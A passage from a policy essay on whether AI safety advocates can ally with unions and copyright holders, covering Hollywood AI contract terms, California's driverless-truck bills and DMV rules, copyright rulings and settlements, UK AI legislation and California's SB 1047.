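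Voss praised the new rule on commercial text and data mining as "progressive" in the final debate, but most of his speech was about other articles. None of the twelve types of argument that Kemmerling tracked concerned text and data mining. Rightsholders had spent three years fighting over YouTube and Google News, and generative AI was not yet a large business.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. When artists complained that this did too little for them, the Commission replied that the AI Act could not go beyond the copyright directive, according to The Irish Times' *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI, but Europe must act* (2025). Piracy Monitor's *2026 review of EC’s Copyright Directive* reports that media and AI companies now disagree over the Commission's 2026 review of the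 directive.

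## Unions and automation: Hollywood contracts and driverless trucks

In 2023 American screenwriters demanded that their employers agree to a ban on training AI with their scripts, which went much further than Europe's opt-out. A union can try to control automation through a contract, backed by the threat of a strike, or through a law. Screenwriters and actors used contracts and won useful terms, though not the ban. The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, wanted a California law requiring a person in every heavy driverless truck. The legislature passed the bill overwhelmingly two years in a row, and the governor vetoed it both times.

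### What the Hollywood strikes won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) opened by demanding that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on work covered by the guild's contract, as quoted in Hyperallergic's *Striking Screenwriters Say No to ChatGPT*. The studios, which bargain together, rejected these demands and offered annual meetings about new technology. Writers went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July.

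The writers' contract met much of the first two demands indirectly, by changing who gets paid. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI does not count as a writer, and its unpublished output does not count as source material. A rewrite normally pays less than a first draft, and an earlier writer can claim part of the screen credit. But if a studio has a chatbot draft a screenplay and then hires someone to fix it, that person counts as the first writer and is paid as one, so the chatbot's draft saves the studio much less. The studio must also tell a writer if material it provides came from AI, and it cannot make the writer use a chatbot.

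The actors' strike lasted 118 days. Most of their AI terms concern digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), the actors' union's summary of the deal, a studio generally needs consent to make a replica and must describe how the replica will be used. If the replica appears in scenes that would have taken the actor three days to shoot, the studio usually owes three days' pay. The studio does not need further consent if the scene stays substantially as scripted. Studios can also use "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters who resemble no identifiable person, as long as they notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

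Neither union won a ban on training. The writers reserved the right to argue that their contract or other law already prohibits it. The actors got regular meetings to discuss payment, "if any", for training synthetic performers on their work. Even a complete ban would have bound only the companies that signed the contract, so it would not have stopped an AI developer from training on a script it found online. The studios can sue such a developer because they generally own the scripts, and in December 2024 the writers' guild wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop the "AI theft" of writers' work.

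### The 2026 contracts

In 2026, both unions agreed without a strike to contracts lasting four years instead of the usual three. Writers cared most about their health fund, which will get at least $321 million in extra contributions, according to the WGA. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI. The contract kept the 2023 AI terms and added a requirement that studios notify the guild if they license scripts for training a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment.

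The actors changed more. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these terms among others:

- Replicas that studios build from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor, get the same protection as scanned ones.
- For productions that start filming from July 2027, a studio needs consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.
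- During a strike, a studio cannot use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- Studios say they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", compared even with a replica of a real actor.

If a studio breaks the last commitment, the union can seek more in damages than the actor would have earned. If the studio owed only the actor's wage, it would lose little by breaking the rule and waiting to see if anyone complained.

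Observers had expected the union to ask for a payment into a fund whenever a studio cast a synthetic performer. People in Hollywood called this the "Tilly Tax", after an AI-generated actress. Studio sources said it was a non-starter, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the vagueness helps, because a studio cannot be sure an arbitrator will side with it, and a dispute could hold up filming for about a month. He was defending his own deal, but the delay would be expensive for a production that had already booked its crew and stages.

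The actors got much the same right as the writers to be notified about AI training. It applies when a studio sells a licence to an unaffiliated company for a commercial system that the public can use. Under that wording, a studio that trains its own in-house model owes no notice, which is a large gap.

More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the contract, but only about 19% of those eligible voted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither contract expires until 2030. The studios had given the writers too little on AI training for their contract to work as a side deal. The writers' guild backed state and federal bills that would make AI developers disclose what they train on. In October 2026 it joined court briefs supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI.

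### The driverless-truck bills

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds since 2018, but in 2023 it was considering lifting the ban. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced a bill, AB 316, to require a trained person on board these vehicles, which range from delivery vans to the largest trucks. The Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316, Aguiar-Curry introduced a nearly identical bill, AB 2286.

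| Bill | Assembly | Senate | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (2023) | 69–4 | 36–2 | Veto, 22 September 2023 |
| AB 2286 (2024) | 70–1 | 31–3 | Veto, 27 September 2024 |

The 2023 votes come from Land Line's *California Senate advances autonomous trucks restriction*, and the 2024 votes from Plural Policy. In California, two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Both bills had passed with more than that, yet the vetoes stood. Support for the bills was probably weaker than the margins suggest. Land Line was predicting a veto when the Senate voted in 2023, so a legislator could please the Teamsters by voting yes and leave the governor to take the blame. Most legislators were Democrats like Newsom, and an override would have meant publicly defying him.

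Newsom said in 2023 that existing regulation was enough. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) added that 35 other jurisdictions had authorised testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that the DMV was drafting strict rules. He rejected the "false binary" between protecting workers and leading in technology. He also said his office had offered several rounds of amendments without success, but he did not describe them, so it is hard to know whether the Teamsters turned down a good offer.

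Support for the bills resembled Yandle's alliance, as highway safety groups made the moral case while drivers had jobs at stake. The industry had respectable partners too, and its trade association counted disability advocates and community groups among more than 50 organisations on its side, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*.

The safety case for the bills was plausible but unproven. A person in the cab might prevent a crash that the software would have caused. But paying that person removes much of the saving from a driverless truck, so fewer companies would buy one. If the trucks turned out to be safer than human drivers, this slower adoption would mean more deaths. The 2023 bill would have required a human operator for at least five years, however well the trucks performed, which is easier to explain as job protection than as a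 safety standard.

### The rules in 2026

The DMV lifted its ban on 28 April 2026. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, a company must first test its heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a driver on board, at least 100,000 of them in California. It must then cover the same distance without a driver before it can get a permit for commercial use. Ten trucks each driving 400 miles a day would finish the first stage in about four months. The rules still exclude hazardous materials, bulk liquids and oversized loads.

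The final rules are looser in one respect than the draft Newsom had cited in his veto. The draft would have restricted heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour. The final version bars them from local roads with limits of 25 or less, with exceptions for direct routes to places such as warehouses and fuel stations.

The Teamsters objected that a change this large belonged in the legislature, where they had been winning votes. Teamsters California (2026) sued the DMV on 5 August, alleging that it had circumvented the law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the lawsuit obstruction in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026). Later that month, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies with permits to test heavy trucks (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge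 Rules*, 2026). The dispute may outlast Newsom's time in office, which ends in January 2027. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn the rules.

### What unions offer an ally

AI safety advocates have expertise but few members. SAG-AFTRA alone has about 160,000, and its strike cost the studios money every day it lasted. Unions also stay in politics between crises. The protest against SOPA peaked on a single day, whereas the Teamsters had a bill on autonomous vehicles before the legislature three years running. The third bill passed the Assembly 57–7 and would require a safety operator on autonomous delivery vehicles (Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, 2025). Unions know legislators well, and some union leaders used to be legislators. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who condemned the 2023 veto as head of the California Labor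 Federation, had served in the Assembly. Unions can also offer endorsements and campaign money, as they did in 2026. A few have supported AI safety legislation, including California's 2024 bill.

In return, unions want help protecting jobs. The Teamsters (2024) said AB 2286 would preserve "hundreds of thousands" of well-paid union jobs, and Gonzalez Fletcher estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in California, according to Fortune (2023). An AI safety group that endorsed such a bill would risk its reputation for expertise on a claim about truck crashes that might prove wrong.

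A strike also has little force against an AI developer, because few of its staff belong to a union. And automation weakens strikes. If trucks drive themselves, the Teamsters lose members, dues and the power to stop freight. The actors' ban on using replicas during strikes is an attempt to prevent a similar loss of power. Unions therefore have a strong reason to act while they still have this power, but they will want to use it to protect their own members' jobs first.

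### One agenda or two

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, that AI safety should prioritise the future of work. They think the field concentrates on misuse and extinction, while the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of people's agency and dignity at work. They cite research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared. Their recommendations include retraining, better unemployment insurance, open AI models, watermarks on AI output, royalties for creators whose work trains models, and a larger role for workers in making AI policy.

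They also answer the objection that safety work should cover only catastrophic risks. They argue that a catastrophe could build up gradually as inequality and unemployment destabilise society, rather than come as a sudden takeover by an AI system. People also influence institutions partly by working in them, so replacing workers could weaken human control over society. This is their best argument, because it makes the loss of work part of the danger that safety advocates worry about. But unemployment insurance would not restore that influence, because a driver living on benefits has an income but can no longer strike.

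A critic can accept that job losses matter a great deal and still argue that preventing a catastrophe requires different laws. The Hollywood terms apply when a studio uses AI on a production, and the truck bills would have applied when a truck drove on a public road. Even if every studio and haulier followed such rules perfectly, an AI developer could still train a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or internally use a model it could not control. Union rules might reduce developers' income a little, but they sell to many other industries.

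Some of the paper's proposals would also divide the two groups. Hazra and colleagues want developers to release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, partly to weaken the largest companies. Many AI safety advocates oppose this for the most capable models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Hazra and colleagues also doubt that slowing AI down would work, since development could move elsewhere. This objection applies both to safety advocates who want a halt and to the Teamsters.

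Whistleblower protection looks like easier common ground. An engineer who learns that her company released a model after it failed a safety test needs protection from dismissal, and so does someone monitoring driverless trucks who sees them repeatedly block fire engines. Many whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, which would often be enough for the truck monitor. But the engineer's company may have done nothing illegal, so she needs a law that also covers reports of serious but legal dangers. Unions have no reason to oppose such a law, but they may not put much effort into it because it would not save drivers' jobs.

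Requiring a human to supervise the machine can improve safety without saving local jobs, so it may serve safety advocates better than unions. California's 2026 rules set licensing and training standards for the people who assist driverless vehicles remotely. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign driving licence meets the licensing standard, so a company can employ those people abroad.

Unions and AI safety advocates agree most closely on testing and disclosure. The rules that the Teamsters are suing over resemble what many safety advocates want for advanced models. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to prepare a "structured safety case", test in stages and report system failures, and that let regulators restrict its operations without shutting it down. Aguiar-Curry's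 2025 bill also called for officials to evaluate safety data before driverless delivery vehicles spread across the state. Unions and safety advocates can campaign together for such data, but they may disagree once they have it. If it showed that driverless trucks crashed less often than human drivers, a safety advocate could accept the trucks, while the Teamsters would lose their best public argument.

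## Copyright and AI training: are rightsholders useful allies?

Screenwriters asked their employers for a ban on AI training and did not get one. Copyright owners in books, music and news could sue under existing law, because training a model involves copying the works it learns from. *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025) reports that more than forty such cases against AI developers were pending in American courts by June 2025. Some AI safety advocates want to help the plaintiffs, although the lawsuits are over pay and control of creative work, not preventing a catastrophe.

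### The case for an alliance

In 2023 an organiser drafted a plan for an AI safety funder to pay for creators' legal action against developers, starting in the European Union. The organiser argued that new safety laws might take years, while courts could enforce copyright and privacy law immediately. Lobbyists could weaken a bill on AI risk, but a company facing a lawsuit could only defend itself. If the first cases went well, similar suits could follow over working conditions, unsafe products and pollution. The plan followed the example of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that fought coal plants one by one over whatever violations it could find.

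One supporter of an alliance with rightsholders compared it to an environmental group helping neighbours oppose a power station. The group objects to the plant's carbon emissions, while the neighbours don't want their view spoiled. The supporter argued that the group should still help them, because a delayed plant costs more and may never open. Lawsuits over novels and paintings could similarly make training data slower and more expensive to get, whether or not the novelists worry about human extinction.

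The plan was also meant to improve relations between the AI safety movement and researchers who study the harm AI already does. These researchers had very little money for their work supporting creators, and some of them resented how much the safety movement had. An unconditional grant might ease that hostility.

Critics of the plan replied that a lost case can set a precedent that makes later ones harder, and that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside the AI companies. The plan also relied on the organiser's view that commercial data mining was illegal in the EU, but the 2019 directive allows it unless the rightsholder has opted out. And a company that is sued can settle before a court decides the case.

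A more formal argument for joining forces came from two physicists at MIT. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modelled a contest between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people and a movement that wants no such limits. The first is split into *m* parts and the second into *n* parts, and the second has *s* times the first's total strength. They fight a series of battles, one part against one part, until one movement has no parts left to lose. In the simplest version, the first movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). Its chance of winning the whole contest is then

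(1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m*+*n*)), where *r* = *sm*/*n*,

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *r* happens to equal 1.

If the opponents are twice as strong as the movement and split into two parts, a united movement wins a third of the time. It wins a fifth of the time if it splits in two, and about 6% of the time if it splits in four. Complete unity is always best against a strong enough opponent.

People in the model join a larger coalition only if the increase in their chance of winning, multiplied by what they would gain from winning, outweighs the burden of joining. Park and Tegmark assume that every member gains the same amount, but whether this holds for rightsholders is disputed. An illustrator might gain a great deal if AI could not replace people. A record label that expects to license its catalogue to AI developers might lose money, so it has reason to leave the coalition as soon as a developer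 offers a good price. The model explains why unity helps people who want the same thing, but it does not establish whether these groups want the same thing.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, opposed this kind of alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). Writing while digital artists were protesting against AI-generated images, he objected to safety advocates adopting the artists' policies on the grounds that any delay was better than none. He had some sympathy for delaying AI for safety reasons, and did not object to advocates arguing for that alongside artists.

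His main point is that AI progress depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and better algorithms. A law that restricts one of them leaves developers free to improve the others, so it changes both what kind of AI they build and how soon they build it. Advocates should therefore choose restrictions that hold back dangerous work more than safety work. Artists seek restrictions that protect their income, and these would hold back dangerous work more than safety work only by coincidence.

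Barnett thought data limits could even make it harder to align AI with the goals its developers intend. If the law allowed training only on public-domain works, a model might resemble someone from more than 95 years ago. Safety researchers might also be unable to use particular recent texts they needed. He also worried that once a legislature had built regulation around copyright, it might be very difficult to replace it with a better system.

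People who replied to the essay made several good points against it:

- Artists were mostly asking for consent and payment, and nobody prominent was proposing to limit training to public-domain works.
- The data most useful for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, is mostly not the kind that artists want to restrict.
- Any strong restriction on data would clearly slow AI development, whereas the harm to alignment research is speculative.
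- Allies do not have to adopt each other's whole programme. They can look for the policies that both want.

Others gave Barnett some support. One thought that models learn human values by imitating human writing, so they would learn those values less well from a narrower range of writers. Another feared that copyright would slow careful developers in the West while less careful ones elsewhere carried on.

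The most careful reply considered how much data safe and unsafe systems would each need. Suppose an unsafe but powerful system needs 100 units of data and a safe one needs 150. A cap of 120 would allow only the unsafe system. A cap of 80 would block both and gain time, but if the government later raised it gradually, developers would reach the unsafe system first. However, today's crude methods might need 300 units to produce anything as powerful, and a cap of 200 would then stop them while still allowing a safe design. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the reply concluded that it is uncertain whether a cap would help.

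The replies rebut Barnett's public-domain example, which was never a likely outcome. They are weaker against his argument that copyright is poorly targeted, because it restricts some of the least dangerous uses of AI the most. A music licence raises the cost of a song generator, but a developer can make a model better at writing code or breaking into computers by training it on programming problems and using a program to check its answers.

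However, Barnett wrote that helping "vaguely friendly groups" to pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI were less than five years away. Many people in the field now expect it sooner than that. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, believes AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

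But the exception also rested on the assumption that advocates would have little else to try. Barnett expected that, given more time, they could openly seek regulation to prevent human extinction, and that this would get easier as AI advanced. By September 2026, more than 70 British legislators supported a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Someone who accepts the short timeline could still reasonably work for that ban instead of on copyright.

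### Doctorow's objection

Cory Doctorow, a novelist who has long campaigned against stronger copyright, argues in *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won’t protect creators* that a law requiring permission for AI training would not get creative workers paid or protect their jobs. Publishers' contracts already take most of a writer's rights. He says the photo agency Getty Images pays photographers as little as it can. If the law gave artists a new right over training, these companies would demand it in the next contract and then sell it to an AI developer.

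On his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, since the bullies will take that too. He also notes that the record labels' association opened a press release about one AI lawsuit by saying its members wanted "partnerships" with AI companies. He thinks the labels would use a right over training to charge developers for building models, rather than to stop them.

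Record labels have since behaved much as he predicted. They sued two AI music generators, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. In October 2025 Universal settled with Udio and agreed to license a new service, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. News publishers had made similar deals without suing. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 while it was suing OpenAI. These were all side deals like those that split the opposition in 1998, and each gave a developer lawful access to more data.

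Doctorow would rather strengthen workers' right to organise, and he cites the writers' strike as an example. This might protect wages better, but it would do no more than copyright to make advanced AI safe. His objection is also weaker for people who own their copyrights. Many novelists do, and the plaintiffs in the largest American case were authors.

### What American courts decided

The first two major rulings came from federal judges in California in June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use because Anthropic used them to produce something very different. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought, but he did not excuse the more than seven million copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

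Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood a market with works that compete with the originals. The two rulings therefore let developers keep training, but they didn't settle whether the next group of authors to sue would lose.

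Copyhype, a pro-copyright blog, highlights what the cases revealed about licensing. Meta began negotiating licences but stopped when it learned that a pirate site had most of the books it wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called licensing a "legal/practice/business slog". So the developers avoided licences partly because they had a free and quick alternative. Enforcing the law against piracy removes that alternative, which lends some support to the claim that lawsuits raise the cost of data.

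Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The maximum for the roughly 500,000 books that the eventual settlement covered would have been $75 billion, enough to ruin the company. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

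The settlement comes to about $3,000 per book before legal fees, which authors and publishers of many titles will split equally. That is a useful sum for a novelist, but it is a one-time payment. Anthropic could afford it. In the same month, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion and that its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. The settlement cost less than an eighth of that funding round, or under four months' revenue. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw any model, and five months later it raised another $30 billion.

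The gap between $75 billion and $1.5 billion shows why it is hard to rely on rightsholders to slow AI down. The threat of damages could have slowed it, but the rightsholders wanted compensation. A bankrupt defendant would have paid them less, and they had no reason to risk that to prevent a disaster they were not suing over.

Rightsholders won more clearly against a much smaller company. As EFF explains, the start-up ROSS Intelligence trained a search tool for lawyers on descriptions of court rulings that lawyers had rewritten from annotations owned by Thomson Reuters, whose Westlaw service dominates legal research. The trial judge first sided with ROSS and then changed his mind. EFF predicted that an appeals court would probably not uphold the second decision, but in September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it, ruling that ROSS's copying was not fair use. The judges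 distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were still pending in November.

The ruling came too late to affect ROSS's business. The company had closed in early 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money.

### Who can afford to pay

A licence for a large archive costs about the same whether the buyer has a thousand customers or a billion. If News Corp's archive costs $50 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 1% of that revenue on the licence, while a start-up that has raised $20 million could not afford it. The owner could charge small buyers less, but may not think the deals are worth negotiating.

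Researchers face the same problem. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that compulsory licences could make machine-learning research prohibitively complicated and expensive. This is a more realistic version of Barnett's worry about safety research than his public-domain example. An academic team training its own model to study how deception develops would need the same texts as a commercial developer, on a much smaller budget, though the licences would hardly affect a team that only tests models built by others.

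Alsup's ruling allows a cheaper way to get books in the United States, which is to buy printed copies and scan them. If each book costs $20 to buy and scan, half a million would cost $10 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's settlement. Many start-ups could afford that, but few university departments could. However, the ruling does not bind other judges, and the contract terms for a newspaper's online archive or a record label's catalogue may forbid such copying.

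The largest developers have not so far acted as though they want expensive licences, though by Stigler's reasoning they might welcome them as a way to keep out competitors. In Disconnect's account, the Chamber of Progress, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, launched a campaign to keep training on copyrighted works legal. It found allies among the activists who had fought the film and music industries in the 2000s. AI safety advocates who sided with rightsholders would be opposing many of the people who helped to defeat SOPA.

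Paying rightsholders has not visibly slowed any large AI developer. A court order to stop training or destroy a model might, but the biggest cases have not produced one. Costly data could reduce the number of companies near the frontier, which some safety advocates would welcome because fewer companies are easier to supervise. But the remaining companies would be the ones whose models worry those advocates most, and they would face less competition and no new duty to test their models.

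### The British fight over training data

The British government was planning rules on copyright and on AI safety at the same time, so the two causes could help or hinder each other. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, a government institute would have vetted new models under the planned bill.

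In 2023 Britain's Conservative ministers retreated from a plan to make copyright law more favourable to AI developers, and talks on a voluntary code collapsed the next year, according to Pinsent Masons. The Labour government tried again in December 2024, proposing to let developers train on any work unless its owner had opted out. This would have brought the law roughly into line with the EU's. Rightsholders objected that there was no agreed technical way to opt out, according to Lewis Silkin's *Unfinished works* (2026). National and regional newspapers ran matching front pages with the slogan "Make it Fair", though Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* disputed that licensing would make things fair.

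The fight moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other things. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, repeatedly added a duty for developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used, and the House of Commons removed it each time. Elton John and Paul McCartney backed the Lords. In June 2025 the Lords gave way in return for the government's promise to publish a report and an economic assessment of its options by 18 March 2026, as Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* explains. When the date came, ministers said the opt-out was no longer their preferred option, but they did not choose another.

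| When | Copyright | AI safety legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Newspapers campaign against the opt-out | Ministers delay the AI bill, fearing a backlash from the Trump administration |
| June 2025 | The data bill passes without a duty to disclose training data | Ministers plan a broader AI bill that includes copyright, for 2026 at the earliest |
| March 2026 | The government drops its preference for an opt-out | Officials expect no AI bill in the next programme of legislation |
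| May 2026 | No new law | The King's Speech, which sets out that programme, contains no AI bill |
| September and October 2026 | MPs ask which minister is responsible for AI and copyright | The government opposes a ban on superintelligence, and a minister cites copyright as a reason not to legislate |

According to Computing, the first delay came because ministers worried about how the Trump administration would react and whether a bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Those worries had nothing to do with artists or copyright, so the sequence of events does not show that copyright simply displaced safety.

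In June 2025, however, ministers combined AI safety and copyright. *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025) reported that they planned a "comprehensive" bill that would include copyright rules and would not be ready for another year. A law on testing dangerous models then depended on an agreement between record labels and technology companies that two governments had failed to secure. There was still no agreement in March 2026, when PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials no longer expected an AI bill that spring. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* confirmed in May that there was none. Combining the two subjects probably delayed safety legislation somewhat, though ministers who feared the American reaction might have found another reason to wait.

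The British government then used copyright as an argument against a safety law. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses, from several parties, urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

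Breese reports that lawyers consulted about this claim, including John Buyers of the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer can lawfully train on material that it owns or has licensed. One that uses other material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A company could therefore license every book, song and photograph it trains on and still build a system nobody could control.

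British copyright law also hardly applies to training abroad. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London for copying its photographs for training, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim in 2025, and Getty took it to the Court of Appeal late in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. *Permission to learn*, by Onward, a think tank that wants looser rules, argues that Britain's copyright law leads developers to train in the United States, Japan or Singapore instead. If that is right, strict copyright law in one country moves training abroad without preventing it, and British users face the same models.

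The copyright campaign has not brought safety advocates many obvious allies either. Keeley would have been a valuable ally, since she was chairing the House of Lords committee that examined AI and copyright when she wrote *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026), but her article was about musicians. House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) contains the list of unfinished work that Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, sent ministers in October. The list covers digital replicas, labels for AI-generated content, licensing and ways for creators to control their work, but not dangerous capabilities. The broadcaster Floella Benjamin did sign the superintelligence letter, but most of the signatories Stan names are politicians.

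Disclosure is the most promising common cause. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asks Parliament to legally require developers to disclose which copyrighted works they used. A safety regulator could use some of the same records to check whether a model had learned from papers on making viruses more infectious, for example. But a law written for songwriters, who need a searchable list of songs, would leave out most of what the regulator needs, such as test results and reports of failures. The petition had about 10,500 signatures by the autumn, compared with more than five million against the European directive. In August the government said it was still considering a disclosure requirement.

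Safety measures have moved a little faster where they did not depend on copyright. In October the government proposed amending a cyber security bill to add powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). At the end of November, after a cyberattack on a government department that probably involved AI tools, Burnham called for people to keep control of AI at every level. His four principles included independent verification, but *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) noted that he still had not committed to new AI laws.

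## California's AI safety bills: a veto and then a law

California's legislature passed two AI safety bills while British ministers kept putting off an AI bill of their own. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

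### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million in computing power to train, as well as versions of those models retrained at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 calculations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

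The bill dealt with "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. A developer's duties came in stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a protocol for testing whether it could cause critical harm.
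2. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model.
4. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. These penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters also had to identify customers who used enough computing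 power to train such a model.

### How the legislature changed it

Wiener's bill started out stricter and less practical. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from that April, describes a version that exempted developers from many duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities before training began and certified this under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model before training it. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every covered model would need a risk assessment. It also clarified that developers only had to be able to shut down copies they controlled, which addressed a common fear among people who download and modify open models.

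Wiener made larger concessions in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's co-sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed a planned new regulator, the threat of perjury charges, and penalties for violations that had not yet caused harm or an imminent risk. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care". Because models behave in unexpected ways, a developer could take reasonable care and still be unable to give reasonable assurance.

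Anthropic had proposed some of these changes, as Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported. The company then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", the closest any leading developer came to endorsing it.

### What each supporter got

SB 1047 had three co-sponsors. The Center for AI Safety's political arm wanted the rules on testing and catastrophic harm. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, also focused on frontier models. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group campaigning through its California branch, was more worried about market power. It told senators that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that start-ups needed.

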